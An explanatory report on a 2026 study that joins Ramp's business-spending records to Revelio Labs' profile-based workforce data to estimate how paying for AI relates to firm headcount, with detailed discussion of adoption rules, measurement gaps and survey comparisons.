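# Linking Ramp spending data to Revelio Labs workforce records to measure AI adoption

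## Why payments to AI vendors were joined to employment records

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), published on 30 June 2026, links what firms pay for artificial intelligence to how many people they employ. It joins card and bill payments from Ramp, which handles business spending, to employment records from Revelio Labs, which reconstructs workforces from online professional profiles. The sample covers 21,559 US firms. Ara Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist, Ryan Stevens is its director of applied science, and Lisa Simon is chief economist at Revelio Labs.

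Among firms that bought AI, the third that spent the most per employee had about 10 percent more staff over the following two years than expected based on the comparison firms. The other two thirds showed no detectable change.

That result required both databases. Ramp's records show whether a firm paid an AI vendor in a given month but not how many people work there, while Revelio's track staff by month but not software purchases. Stevens had already used Ramp data alone in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which followed spending on online freelance marketplaces. It found that firms with heavy freelance spending before ChatGPT later spent more on AI and less on freelancers, with about three cents of new AI spending for each dollar cut from freelance work. Card and bill payments include what a firm spends on freelancers, but he needed a second source to measure the effect on its own employees.

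### What exposure scores leave out

Most earlier studies of AI and jobs had no direct record of which firms used AI. Economists instead used AI exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether or not any firm uses it. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built the most widely used set in 2024. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US database, used GPT-4 to rate which tasks a language model could help with, and combined the ratings into one score per occupation. Other researchers have matched the text of AI patents to job descriptions, or linked AI benchmark results to the abilities an occupation requires.

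Two hypothetical firms illustrate the weakness. Alder and Birch are online retailers with 50 employees each: 30 customer service agents, whose occupation has an exposure score of 0.6, and 20 warehouse workers, whose occupation scores 0.1. Each firm's average exposure is (30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.40. In March 2024 Alder starts paying for AI tools and Birch does not. Two years later Alder has 58 employees and Birch still has 50.

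A researcher who has only the scores learns that firms with an exposure of 0.40 grew by 8 percent on average. The average would have been the same if Birch had grown to 58 while Alder stayed at 50. The researcher wants to understand the difference between the two firms but can't do so from the scores, which are identical. Payment records distinguish the two firms.

Payment records also show when a firm started paying for AI. An occupation's AI exposure score is usually a fixed number, the same in 2021 as in 2026, so researchers have to get the timing from another source, and most use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. With that date, anything else that hit the same occupations at about the same time can be mistaken for an effect of AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out that AI models could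 do rather little in 2022 and that the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. It cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the rate rises began but before ChatGPT was released.

People also use AI for fewer tasks than it could do. Kharazian and colleagues cite work by Anthropic's economists, who found meaningful use of Claude in only 33 percent of computer and mathematical tasks, though 94 percent were feasible in theory. Kharazian and colleagues also cite a comparison of seven exposure measures in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another.

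Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, argues that the scores are better than most people think, because the Eloundou scores correlate strongly with later use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and because a worthless score would not predict changes in employment at all. Both arguments seem right, but they concern only occupations. A score can rank accountants and roofers perfectly and still not help distinguish one accounting firm from another. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, use such a score and checked it against adoption, but they still warn that it "is not a measure of adoption".

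### The Stanford study of ADP payrolls

The best-known result from exposure scores comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to September 2025. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score and tracked employment in each group by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by about 16 percent in relative terms. The differences for older workers were much smaller, and none was statistically significant.

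The 16 percent is a relative figure that comes from comparing more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. The comparison uses a statistical term for each firm and month that absorbs whatever affects all of that firm's jobs equally. This term was meant to remove shocks such as a fall in sales, but it would also remove any general growth that AI brought to a firm. If AI let Alder expand its customer service and warehouse staff by 16 percent each, this method would show no change.

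The Stanford decline and the Ramp–Revelio gain don't contradict each other, because the first describes which jobs declined relative to others within firms, whatever those firms bought, and the second describes the total size of firms that bought AI. Erik Brynjolfsson gave another reason both could hold in a reply to the Ramp study on X, writing that firms that adopt AI may grow by taking market share from firms that don't (quoted in Herrera, 2026, *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, Fortune). Employment could then rise at the adopters while exposed occupations shrink across the economy.

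In the August 2026 revision of their Stanford paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replace the 16 percent headline figure with a simpler one that needs no statistical model. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). They find no widespread job loss across the economy. They call their facts descriptive rather than causal, which is justified because the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from about 18 percentage points to about 9 when they control for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

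The November 2025 version ends with the remark that future work would benefit from better data on which firms adopt AI, because such data would give sharper variation for estimating causal effects. Kharazian and colleagues quote the 16 percent figure and present their own paper as filling that gap.

Kharazian (2026) wrote in his launch letter, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, that the ideal dataset described in a recent Stanford paper would use "business spend data", and that the paper cited Ramp's specifically. He did not name the paper, but the closest match is Chandar's essay of October 2025, which makes the case for spending data less strongly. Chandar's ideal was a continuous index of how much each firm uses AI. He listed several ways to build one, including counts of tokens (the units of text that AI models process), users or conversations, and said that business spending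 "seems promising as well".

Chandar discussed Ramp's existing AI index, which then put adoption at about 44 percent of firms, but he noted that it recorded very little use of Google's Gemini and missed people who use consumer apps for work. He also described an experiment that would be better than any record of purchases, in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms. Payment records show when a firm bought AI, but firms don't decide to buy it at random, which is the main reason the Ramp–Revelio estimate is hard to interpret.

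### What Ramp and Revelio Labs sell

Ramp provides corporate cards and a service for paying invoices. It says it handles more than $100 billion of spending a year for over 50,000 US businesses, most of it through invoices. Each transaction comes with an itemised receipt or bill, which lets Ramp's economists look for AI purchases. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, gathers public online profiles and turns them into job histories with employers, titles, dates, seniority and estimated salaries. It then adjusts the totals because some kinds of workers are more likely than others to have a profile.

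Both companies gain if people take the result seriously. Ramp says it does not sell its data, so its benefit is reputational. Kharazian compares the research programme to the think tanks that big banks set up after the financial crisis, partly to build their brands, and says the goal is to make Ramp the most credible source on how companies spend. Ramp says the readers of the lab's newsletter include executives at three of the top AI model companies and most of Silicon Valley's venture capital world. Those readers will enjoy hearing that heavy AI spending goes with growth, as will customers who have just signed AI contracts. Ramp's *Business spend signals*, a report for businesses, repeats the finding under the heading "AI-pilled firms are growing headcount". Revelio benefits more directly, because each prominent study that uses its profile data as a fair count of employees advertises the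 product.

The paper lists the authors' employers on its first page but has no conflict-of-interest statement. None of this makes the estimate wrong. Stevens's freelance paper used the same Ramp data and reported bad news for freelancers, which counts against the idea that Ramp publishes only favorable results. The employers' interests show more in how the findings are presented. The paper describes the firms that adopt AI as a highly selected group and the mechanism behind their growth as unresolved, while the launch letter is headlined "We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs" and advises young people to choose the employer that uses AI. Because Ramp does not sell its records, outside economists cannot buy them and repeat the analysis.

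### Panels, stocks, flows and control groups

The linked data form a monthly panel, a table that follows the same firms over time. Each row gives one firm's AI spending and number of employees in one month. The panel covers the 62 months from January 2021 to February 2026, though not every firm appears in every month. A panel can show whether firms grew after they started using AI, while a single survey could show only whether AI users are larger than other firms.

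Headcount is a stock, the number of employees at one moment. Hiring and departures are flows, the numbers of people who join and leave over a period. Headcount can therefore rise without any increase in hiring. For example, a firm might have 50 employees, with ten people leaving and ten joining each year. If departures drop to four while hiring stays at ten, the firm ends the year with 56 employees, an increase of 12 percent.

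This study's headcount result has already been misreported as a hiring result. The paper estimates that entry-level headcount rose 12 percent at heavy AI spenders. Kharazian's letter reports this correctly in one place but says in another that entry-level hiring grew 12 percent, and Herrera repeated the second version in Fortune. More hiring may well have caused the rise, but the headcount figure cannot establish that. The Stanford study measured both hiring and departures, and it attributes the decline in employment among exposed young workers to reduced hiring because departures had not increased.

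A before-and-after comparison needs a control group to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose a set of adopters grows from an average of 50 employees to 56, a rise of 12 percent. If similar firms without AI grew from 50 to 53 over the same months, 6 points of that rise would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining 6 points are the estimated effect of AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups are similar. In the Ramp–Revelio sample, the median adopter was already growing by 6.0 percent a year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never did. With a poorly matched control group, the estimated effect would include growth that was already under way.

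### From two databases to one estimate

Kharazian and colleagues turn raw receipts and profiles into a single percentage in seven steps. Spending and adoption dates come only from Ramp's records, and headcount comes only from Revelio's. The intensity groups, the control group and the final estimate depend on all three, so an early mistake affects later results. If Alder's staff paid for AI on personal cards for six months before the company bought a subscription, the second step dates its adoption six months late, and any growth in those months counts as growth before AI.

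1. The authors sort the purchases on Ramp's receipts and bills into AI and everything else, and add up each firm's AI spending by month.
2. They date adoption to the first month of the earliest run of three consecutive months with at least $100 of AI spending in each.
3. From Revelio's weighted profiles they estimate each firm's headcount for every month, in total and by seniority and type of job.
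4. They match Ramp's customers to Revelio's companies by web domain, and keep firms that are large enough and use Ramp regularly.
5. They divide a firm's average monthly AI spending over its first three months of adoption by its headcount in the month before. The top third of adopters on this measure form the high-intensity group.
6. As a control group they take firms of the same intensity that will adopt AI later but have not done so yet.
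7. They compare the growth of the two groups for each set of firms that adopted in the same month, and average the differences over the two years after adoption.

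## Deciding from purchases which firms have adopted AI, and when

Kharazian and colleagues date adoption from purchases alone, so they cannot distinguish a firm whose staff use AI without paying for it from one that does not use AI. A firm that pays in an unusual pattern can end up with the wrong adoption date or none.

### How Ramp identifies AI purchases

Ramp's economists have the date, amount, merchant and paying firm for each card payment or bank transfer that clears. They often also have the line items, which are the individual entries on a receipt or bill. Bank transfers carried 66 percent of the spending in the Ramp data behind *Payrolls to Prompts*, so a researcher with only card records would have seen about a third of the spending.

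Card networks give each merchant a category code, but these codes are not enough to identify companies consistently, so Ramp keeps its own merchant database. In the notes to its Ramp AI Index, a monthly measure of how many of its customers pay for AI, Ramp (2026) explains how it identifies AI purchases. Software extracts the text from receipts and bills that customers upload, and Ramp uses the merchant's name and the line items together to classify each purchase. Kharazian and colleagues use the index to identify AI spending in their study.

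A merchant's name is enough for a company that sells little except AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google sells advertising, office software and cloud computing as well as its Gemini models, so the line item has to show what the customer bought. In his freelance study Stevens left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because he could not isolate spending on their AI products. The classification in the newer paper is meant to cover these products:

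- large language models, for example through subscriptions to a chat assistant
- API tokens, the metered units that firms pay for when their own software sends text to a model
- coding agents, which write and edit software
- GPU cloud, meaning rented time on the chips that train and run AI models
- model serving and inference, meaning services that host a model and run it on request
- AI image and video generators
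- AI search and research software

The paper does not list the vendors, so outsiders cannot check which ones Ramp counts as AI vendors. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used a "fairly narrow definition" that included the main language-model companies, AI infrastructure providers and a few specialised AI vendors. An accounting package with some AI features would probably not count. Ramp also changed the index that month to capture more of what large customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian and colleagues published on 30 June and do not say which version of the index they used. If they used the older one, they may have missed some large contracts or dated them too late.

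GPU cloud, model serving and API tokens raise a different problem, because companies also buy them to build products. Suppose a start-up sells an AI assistant to dentists and pays Anthropic for every question the dentists ask. The start-up counts as an AI adopter, and its AI spending rises with its sales. If it hires more people because AI products are selling well, the study attributes that growth to adoption. This would make AI look better for employment than it is at firms that only use it. The problem could be large, since Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (January 2026) reports that the biggest spenders on Anthropic are technology companies that buy mostly through the API.

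### The adoption rule

The rule requires three consecutive months with at least $100 of AI spending in each. If S(t) is a firm's AI spending in month t, in dollars, its adoption month G is

G = min { t : S(t) ≥ 100, S(t+1) ≥ 100, S(t+2) ≥ 100 }

A firm with no such run is a never-adopter. Kharazian and colleagues wanted to count sustained purchases by the organisation and exclude one-off experiments by employees and incidental payments. They do not explain why they set the threshold at $100 rather than $50 or $500, and they report no results for other thresholds.

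An entry-level subscription costs $20 to $30 a month, according to JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), so $100 pays for roughly four or five people. One curious employee would not normally spend that much, but a small team would.

The share of firms that the $100 threshold excludes depends on their size. JPMorganChase tracked AI payments from the accounts of 4.6 million small businesses. In 2025 the median business that paid for AI spent about $28 a month, and three quarters spent about $90 or less, so most would fall below the threshold. However, many of those businesses have no employees, while the Ramp–Revelio sample has a minimum headcount. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger budgets in a survey of 734 financial executives. Among firms with fewer than 500 workers,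 the median planned AI spending for 2026 was $12,500, or about $1,040 a month. That includes training and other services, but the threshold would exclude few firms with budgets like these.

Larger firms also reach a fixed spending threshold more easily. A threshold of $100 is 10 cents per employee at a firm with 1,000 employees and $10 per employee at a firm with ten. The threshold therefore causes some of the measured rise in adoption with firm size.

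A small firm can cross the $100 threshold because it hired someone. For example, a consultancy might pay $30 a month for each of its three analysts to use an AI assistant, or $90 in total. If it hires a fourth analyst, its bill rises to $120, and the rule dates its adoption to that month, even though it was already using AI before the hire. If that hire was the start of a growth spurt, the later hires would look like a result of AI. Some of the not-yet adopters it is compared with are below $100 because they have not been hiring. This would exaggerate the effect of AI, though only through firms whose spending is close to the threshold.

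Because adoption requires three months of purchases in a row, it can't be identified until two months after the first. The data end in February 2026, so the latest possible adoption month is December 2025.

Once a firm has adopted AI, Kharazian and colleagues treat it as an adopter for good, even if it stops paying. They give no reason, but there are at least two. Their statistical method assumes that firms do not switch back. Firms may also cancel their AI subscriptions because business is bad, and dropping those firms would leave a group of adopters that had done unusually well. But the adopter group then includes firms that no longer use AI, which pulls the estimated effect toward zero.

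If token prices keep falling, later adopters that pay by the token will also have to use AI more heavily to meet the threshold. Kharazian and colleagues plan to add later adopters to their study. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by late summer. At those prices, $100 bought about 87 million tokens in March and about 147 million by late summer.

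### The rule applied to six payment histories

The table applies the rule to six invented firms, including Alder, the retailer that started paying for AI in March 2024. It also applies two looser definitions. The Ramp AI Index counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays any amount for AI, and JPMorganChase counts any firm that has ever paid for AI.

| Firm | AI payments, March to August 2024 | Adoption month under the rule | In the index in August? | Has ever paid? |
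|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $150 every month | March | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | $400 in March for a trial, then nothing | None | No | Yes |
| Elm | $120 in March, April and May, then nothing | March | No | Yes |
| Hazel | $6,000 in March for a one-year contract | None | No, unless Ramp spreads the payment | Yes |
| Maple | $300 in March and April, nothing in May, $600 in June, $300 in July and August | June | Yes | Yes |
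| Rowan | $90 every month | None | Yes | Yes |

The rule classifies Alder and Cedar as intended. It counts Elm as an adopter for the rest of the study, although Elm used AI for only three months. It never counts Rowan as an adopter, although Rowan has paid for AI longer than Elm did.

Hazel is the most worrying case because firms often buy business software on annual contracts. Spreading its $6,000 over the year would give $500 a month and date Hazel's adoption to March. But the paper describes adding up cleared spending by month and does not mention spreading payments. Taken literally, that method puts the whole $6,000 in March and makes Hazel a never-adopter, however many times it renews. Ramp says its index draws on "contract and transaction data", so its economists may have the contract terms needed to spread payments.

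If Hazel buys nothing else, it has no effect on the main estimate, which compares only firms that the rule counts as adopters at some point. The result would then describe fewer firms that pay annually. But if Hazel also starts buying $200 of API tokens a month in March 2025, the rule dates its adoption a year late. During that year Hazel can serve as a not-yet adopter, an example of how firms grow without AI, even though it is already using AI. Any effect of AI on its headcount then makes the not-yet adopters look more like the adopters, which pulls the estimate toward zero.

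Maple paid a single invoice a month late, and this moved its adoption date by three months. Seasonal dips could also shift the date for a firm that pays by usage and spends a little over $100. Ramp has seen AI spending fall around August, November and December, when many people are on holiday. Some transactions also reach Ramp's dataset late. Its estimate of what the top 1 percent of AI buyers spent per employee in July 2026 rose by about 8 percent after more of that month's transactions came in. Late records are probably a small problem for the jobs paper, since its data end four months before publication.

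### AI use that leaves no payment

Ramp acknowledges that its records leave out free tools and the personal accounts that employees use for work. A Census Bureau survey that asked separately about firms and their workers provides some evidence of how common this is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23 percent of firms. So in at least 5 percent of firms, workers used AI but the firm reported no use in a business function. The true share is higher, because some firms reported use by the business but none by workers.

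AI that comes with other software is harder to detect. In December 2025 the index showed only 4.3 percent of businesses paying Google for AI, but Ramp warned that the index was probably missing firms that got Gemini as part of Google Workspace, Google's office software. Such a firm may pay the same Workspace bill before and after its staff start using Gemini, so the bill may not show when the firm adopted AI.

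Firms can also buy access to AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The charge then appears on a cloud bill along with storage and computing, where it can't be identified without an itemised breakdown. Since this way of buying suits firms with programmers and large cloud budgets, Ramp's data may miss some heavy users.

Finally, a firm may pay for AI through another bank or card company. A firm that pays OpenAI by invoice, and moves its cards to Ramp in January but its supplier invoices in July, seems to start using AI in July. Kharazian and colleagues leave a firm out of the main analysis if it adopts AI less than three months after qualifying for the sample. This guards against firms that were already using AI when they joined Ramp, but it would miss one that moved its payments over in stages.

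All these gaps lower the measured adoption rate. Their effect on the headcount estimate depends on whether the firm eventually starts paying through Ramp. A firm that only ever uses free tools is recorded as a never-adopter and left out of the main comparison. A firm that uses free tools for a year and then buys subscriptions gets an adoption date that is too late, as Alder would if its staff first paid on personal cards. During that year, it also serves as a control even though it already uses AI. Both errors usually move the estimate toward zero, whether the true effect is positive or negative. But if the effect builds slowly, a late date could leave out the early months when the effect is small, and so overstate it.

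Payment records can also overcount adopters, because a firm can buy AI subscriptions that nobody uses. Counting such firms as adopters makes any effect of AI on the firms that do use it look smaller.

### Why published adoption rates range from 17 to 78 percent

The adoption rate on Ramp's index was 56.8 percent in October 2026, up one point from September, according to the Ramp Economics Lab. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presented the September figure as the share of "all businesses" that had paid for AI, but the index covers only Ramp's customers, who are more inclined toward technology than most firms. Ramp (2025) called the objection about its customers "a fair criticism" when it introduced the index, but replied that the index also misses free tools and personal accounts, which lowers its estimate.

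Surveys give both lower and higher rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time and found a rate of 69 percent overall and 78 percent in the United States. Kharazian and colleagues plot both figures as benchmarks, but the figures are not independent because the American survey is one of the four used to calculate the overall rate.

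The next table puts the measures side by side at roughly the same date, the end of 2025.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| JPMorganChase | A small business has ever paid for AI | 17.7% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, final sample | At least $100 a month for three months in a row | 26% |
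| Ramp, AI Index | Any payment for AI in the month | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | The firm uses at least one technology on a list | 69% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, United States | The same | 78% |

The 26 percent is 5,633 adopters out of 21,559 firms. It is far below the index partly because the rule is stricter, and partly because the sample excludes many firms that were already paying for AI when they joined Ramp. The paper says its adoption rate is closer to the executive surveys than to the Census figure. That cannot be true of 26 percent, so the comparison presumably uses a wider group of linked firms that includes these early adopters.

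The index can fall when firms cancel their subscriptions, but the share of firms that have met the adoption rule and JPMorganChase's share that have ever paid can fall only if the set of firms changes. JPMorganChase's figure of 17.7 percent is low mainly because so many small businesses have no employees. Among those with employees, 26.1 percent had paid for AI by the end of 2025.

The Census Bureau's rate of AI adoption depends heavily on the wording of its question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Some people answered no although they used it for hiring or accounting, and others thought the question did not apply because they did not see their business as producing anything. When the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, the measured rate nearly doubled to 18 percent. Ramp had rightly criticised the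 old wording for months. The new rate is still less than half of Ramp's for the same month, so the wording accounted for only part of the gap.

Executive surveys give large firms more weight. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) points out that the 78 percent weights firms by employment, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The Census rate counts every firm equally. For example, suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 310, and only the large firm and one small firm use AI. The adoption rate is 20 percent if firms count equally, but 80 percent if they are weighted by employment, because the two adopters employ 320 of the 400 workers.

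Allen thinks differences in the surveys' samples and in what they measure are probably the biggest reason their results disagree. The Census data suggest that weighting explains only part of the gap. When Bonney and colleagues weight the Census answers by employment, the rate rises from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 percent.

The list of technologies probably explains much of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives which technologies their firm used, from a list that included machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with robots but no language model counts as an AI user. Only 41 percent of firms in the four countries used language models to generate text. For the United States, Allen gives an employment-weighted figure of 54 percent for language models. These figures are better benchmarks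 for Ramp's data than 69 and 78 percent, because most of what Ramp counts is generative AI or the computing needed to run it.

The remaining 22-point gap between 54 percent and the Census Bureau's 32 percent may depend partly on who answers. A chief executive may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not, and about 10 percent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI. Allen doubts that unapproved use by employees still explains much of the gap, because executives already report so much use.

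Other surveys report even higher rates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but 36 percent of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

### Adoption by sector and firm size

By December 2025, 53.7 percent of Information firms in the Ramp–Revelio sample had adopted AI, the highest rate of any sector. Information includes software, internet and media companies. Arts, entertainment and recreation had the lowest rate, 11.3 percent. The top two sectors are the same in the table's two other sources, which cover later months.

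| Sector | Ramp–Revelio sample, December 2025 | Ramp AI Index, September 2026 | Census survey, early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 53.7% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 43.6% | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 36.0% | – | – |
| Manufacturing | 22.8% | 60.9% | – |
| Retail trade | 21.7% | 49.9% | about 14% |
| Construction | 15.1% | 43.2% | – |
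| Health care | 14.3% | 42.5% | – |
| Accommodation and food services | 11.5% | 33.0% | – |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 11.3% | – | – |

The ranking seems reliable, but the levels in the first column probably understate adoption even among Ramp's customers, because the sample leaves out firms that adopted AI before or soon after joining Ramp. This probably affects Information most, since its firms tended to start early. Kharazian and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that firms with many people writing software, analysing data or handling documents can find immediate uses for generative AI.

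Adoption also rises with firm size, but the paper's chart and text give different figures. In the chart, 14.3 percent of firms with fewer than 10 employees had adopted AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 10 to 49, 30.9 percent of those with 50 to 99 and 38.6 percent of those with 100 to 249. The rate was 41.5 percent for firms with 250 to 999 employees and 40.0 percent for larger ones. The text gives 12 percent for the smallest firms and "about 41–43 percent" for those above 250 employees.

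The chart and the text also give different adoption rates for firms grouped by their share of engineers. The chart shows adoption rising from 11.8 percent at firms with no engineers to 38.5 percent where engineers make up 30 to 50 percent of staff, then falling to 32.9 percent where they are the majority. The text gives 9 percent for firms with no engineers and about 36 percent at the peak. The authors may have updated the charts but not the text. The differences are two or three points and the pattern is the same, but the charts are safer to cite because their notes identify the sample.

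## Counting employees and hiring from online profiles

Half of the adopters in the study had fewer than 47 employees just before they adopted AI, and firms of that size rarely publish their headcount. Kharazian and colleagues therefore estimate each firm's monthly headcount from Revelio's profiles, which come from sites such as LinkedIn, and adjust for employees who have no profile.

### From a profile to an employee

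Suppose Maya joins Alder, the online retailer, in June 2024. Her profile lists her employer as "Alder Shop" and her job title as "Customer Happiness Hero". She also has an old profile from college that she has forgotten.

Revelio first removes fake accounts and merges duplicates, as it explains in *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), the guide to its national job figures. Signs of a fake include an unusual number of connections for the person's seniority, very frequent job changes and numbers in the name. To find duplicates, Revelio groups profiles with matching details such as name, education and work history, scores how similar each pair is, and merges pairs that score above a threshold so that each person counts once.

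Revelio then has to identify her employer. People at Bank of America may write "BofA" on their profiles. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, a guide for clients, describes a model that links every version of a company's name to one identifier. If the model links "Alder Shop" to another company, Revelio counts her as that company's employee instead of Alder's.

Maya's job title gives little information about what she does, so Revelio also uses her job description, skills, earlier titles and personal connections to assign an occupation. It classifies her as a customer service worker. This occupation determines her job category in the study and how many people her profile represents.

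### Seven levels of seniority

Revelio assigns each job one of seven seniority levels, and Kharazian and colleagues combine these into three groups. The manager-plus group is part of the non-entry group.

| Level | Name | Revelio's examples | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry | Accounting intern, paralegal | Entry-level |
| 2 | Junior | Bookkeeper, legal adviser | Entry-level |
| 3 | Associate | Senior tax accountant, attorney | Non-entry |
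| 4 | Manager | Account manager, lead lawyer | Non-entry, manager-plus |
| 5 | Director | Chief of accountants, head of legal | Non-entry, manager-plus |
| 6 | Executive | Managing director, law partner | Non-entry, manager-plus |
| 7 | Senior executive | CFO, CEO | Non-entry, manager-plus |

The seniority level depends on the person as well as the job. Revelio Labs averages three scores, one based on the person's current title, company and industry, one on the length and seniority of their previous jobs, and one on their age.

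So two people with the same job can end up in different groups. Suppose Maya is 23 and Alder hires Frank, a 48-year-old former store manager, to do the same work. Revelio does not publish its scale, but if the job scores 1.5 for both of them, and work history and age each score 1 for Maya and 4 for Frank, their averages are about 1.2 and 3.2, and only Maya counts as entry-level. If Alder replaced Frank with another 23-year-old, its entry-level headcount would rise even though its jobs had not changed.

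The entry-level group is also large, making up 42 percent of staff at the average adopter and 50 percent at the average never-adopter. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses Revelio data for 5,414 mostly large companies, where the two lowest levels account for about 60 percent of staff. Entry-level headcount therefore includes many people who left college long ago, and covers a much broader group than the 22-to-25-year-olds in the Stanford payroll study.

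### How many people one profile stands for

Revelio has more than 100 million US profiles, which cover about two thirds of employed people. Office workers are more likely to have one than manual workers. To correct for this, Revelio gives each profile a sampling weight:

weight = 1 / (probability that such a worker has a profile)

In Revelio Labs' example, an engineer in the United States has a 90 percent chance of having a profile, so each engineer's profile counts as 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 people. A nurse in Germany has a 25 percent chance, so each nurse's profile counts as 4 people.

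Suppose the same two rates apply at Juniper, an invented firm that makes software for care homes and employs 12 engineers and 8 nurses. Revelio finds profiles for 11 of the engineers and 2 of the nurses. It estimates that Juniper has 11 × 1.1 + 2 × 4 = 20.1 employees, very close to the actual 20.

Juniper's result depended on luck, however. If each of its eight nurses has a 25 percent chance of having a profile, exactly two will have one only 31 percent of the time. If three had profiles, the estimate would be 24.1 employees. There is a 10 percent chance that none would, in which case Revelio would estimate about 12.

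The estimated total can also change when someone changes jobs within the firm. If one of the two nurses with profiles became an engineer, her weight would drop from 4 to 1.1, and Juniper's estimated total would fall by about three people even though nobody had left.

Revelio estimates the probabilities by comparing the number of profiles in each occupation with government employment figures. For firm-level data, it describes weights that vary by occupation and country but not by employer. However, coverage also differs between employers. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024) uses another vendor's résumé data, which covered 42 to 46 percent of Microsoft's US staff between 2021 and 2023 but only 29 to 30 percent of Apple's and 24 to 28 percent of SpaceX's. The mix of jobs must explain some of that gap, since Apple has many retail workers, but probably not all of it.

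A stable gap has little effect on estimates of growth. If Revelio always finds 80 percent of Alder's staff, it records growth from 40 to 46.4 employees instead of from 50 to 58, and both are increases of 16 percent. Coverage at the three companies was fairly stable over the three years. But even a stable gap would make Alder's AI spending per employee look too high.

### Late updates and silent exits

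Maya starts in June but does not update her profile until August, and Revelio may not collect the new version until September. Until then, Alder's June headcount is too low. People are especially slow to record that they have lost a job, so recent departures tend to be missing too.

Revelio corrects for this reporting lag by comparing old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones. For example, suppose a March snapshot shows two departures in February. If only half of a month's departures had appeared by that stage in the past, its model would predict four in total. The model also accounts for seasonal patterns, known layoffs and the company's usual hiring.

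It is not clear whether the study's headcounts include this correction. Revelio Labs' *Datasets* lists both a file of individual jobs and a feed of monthly totals for each company. The correction affects the monthly totals, because it adds moves that no profile shows yet. Kharazian and colleagues describe adding up and weighting worker-level records, which sounds more like the file of individual jobs. They do not mention the lag model, but they did end the data four months before publication to reduce the bias.

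Four months will not help with people who never update their profiles. Revelio Labs calls departures into unemployment, retirement, caregiving or gig work "silent exits" and acknowledges that profiles are less likely to record them. This is a serious weakness in a study of whether AI causes job losses. Someone Alder dismissed after buying AI may still appear to work there if they have not found another job. The bias cancels out if silent exits are equally common at the comparison firms, but not if AI makes them more common at adopters.

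### Methods documented only for the national figures

Much of what Revelio has published about its methods is about Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS), its monthly estimates for the whole US economy. Some of those methods may not apply to the counts for individual firms.

| Step | Guides to the firm-level data | National statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fake and duplicate profiles | Not described | Removed or merged |
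| Weights | By occupation and country | By occupation, metropolitan area and industry, plus a multiplier for each company |
| Smallest firms | No minimum given | At least five observed profiles |
| Interns and freelancers | Interns appear in level 1, and contingent workers count | Excluded |
| Reporting lag | Corrected in the monthly totals | Corrected |
| Seasonal adjustment | Not described | Applied to headcount |

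Revelio probably removes fake profiles from all its data, since paying clients would have little use for them. It is less clear whether it also applies its company multipliers to all its data. To set a multiplier, Revelio compares the number of people it observes at a company with the number in the company's annual report, then scales its count up or down accordingly. This would correct for differences like the one between Microsoft and SpaceX. Raymond and Dillon write that the adjusted series they used in 2026 were calibrated against such filings, so Revelio may now do this for firm-level data too. But a small private retailer like Alder files no annual report with regulators, so Revelio would have to guess its multiplier from other firms or leave its count unscaled.

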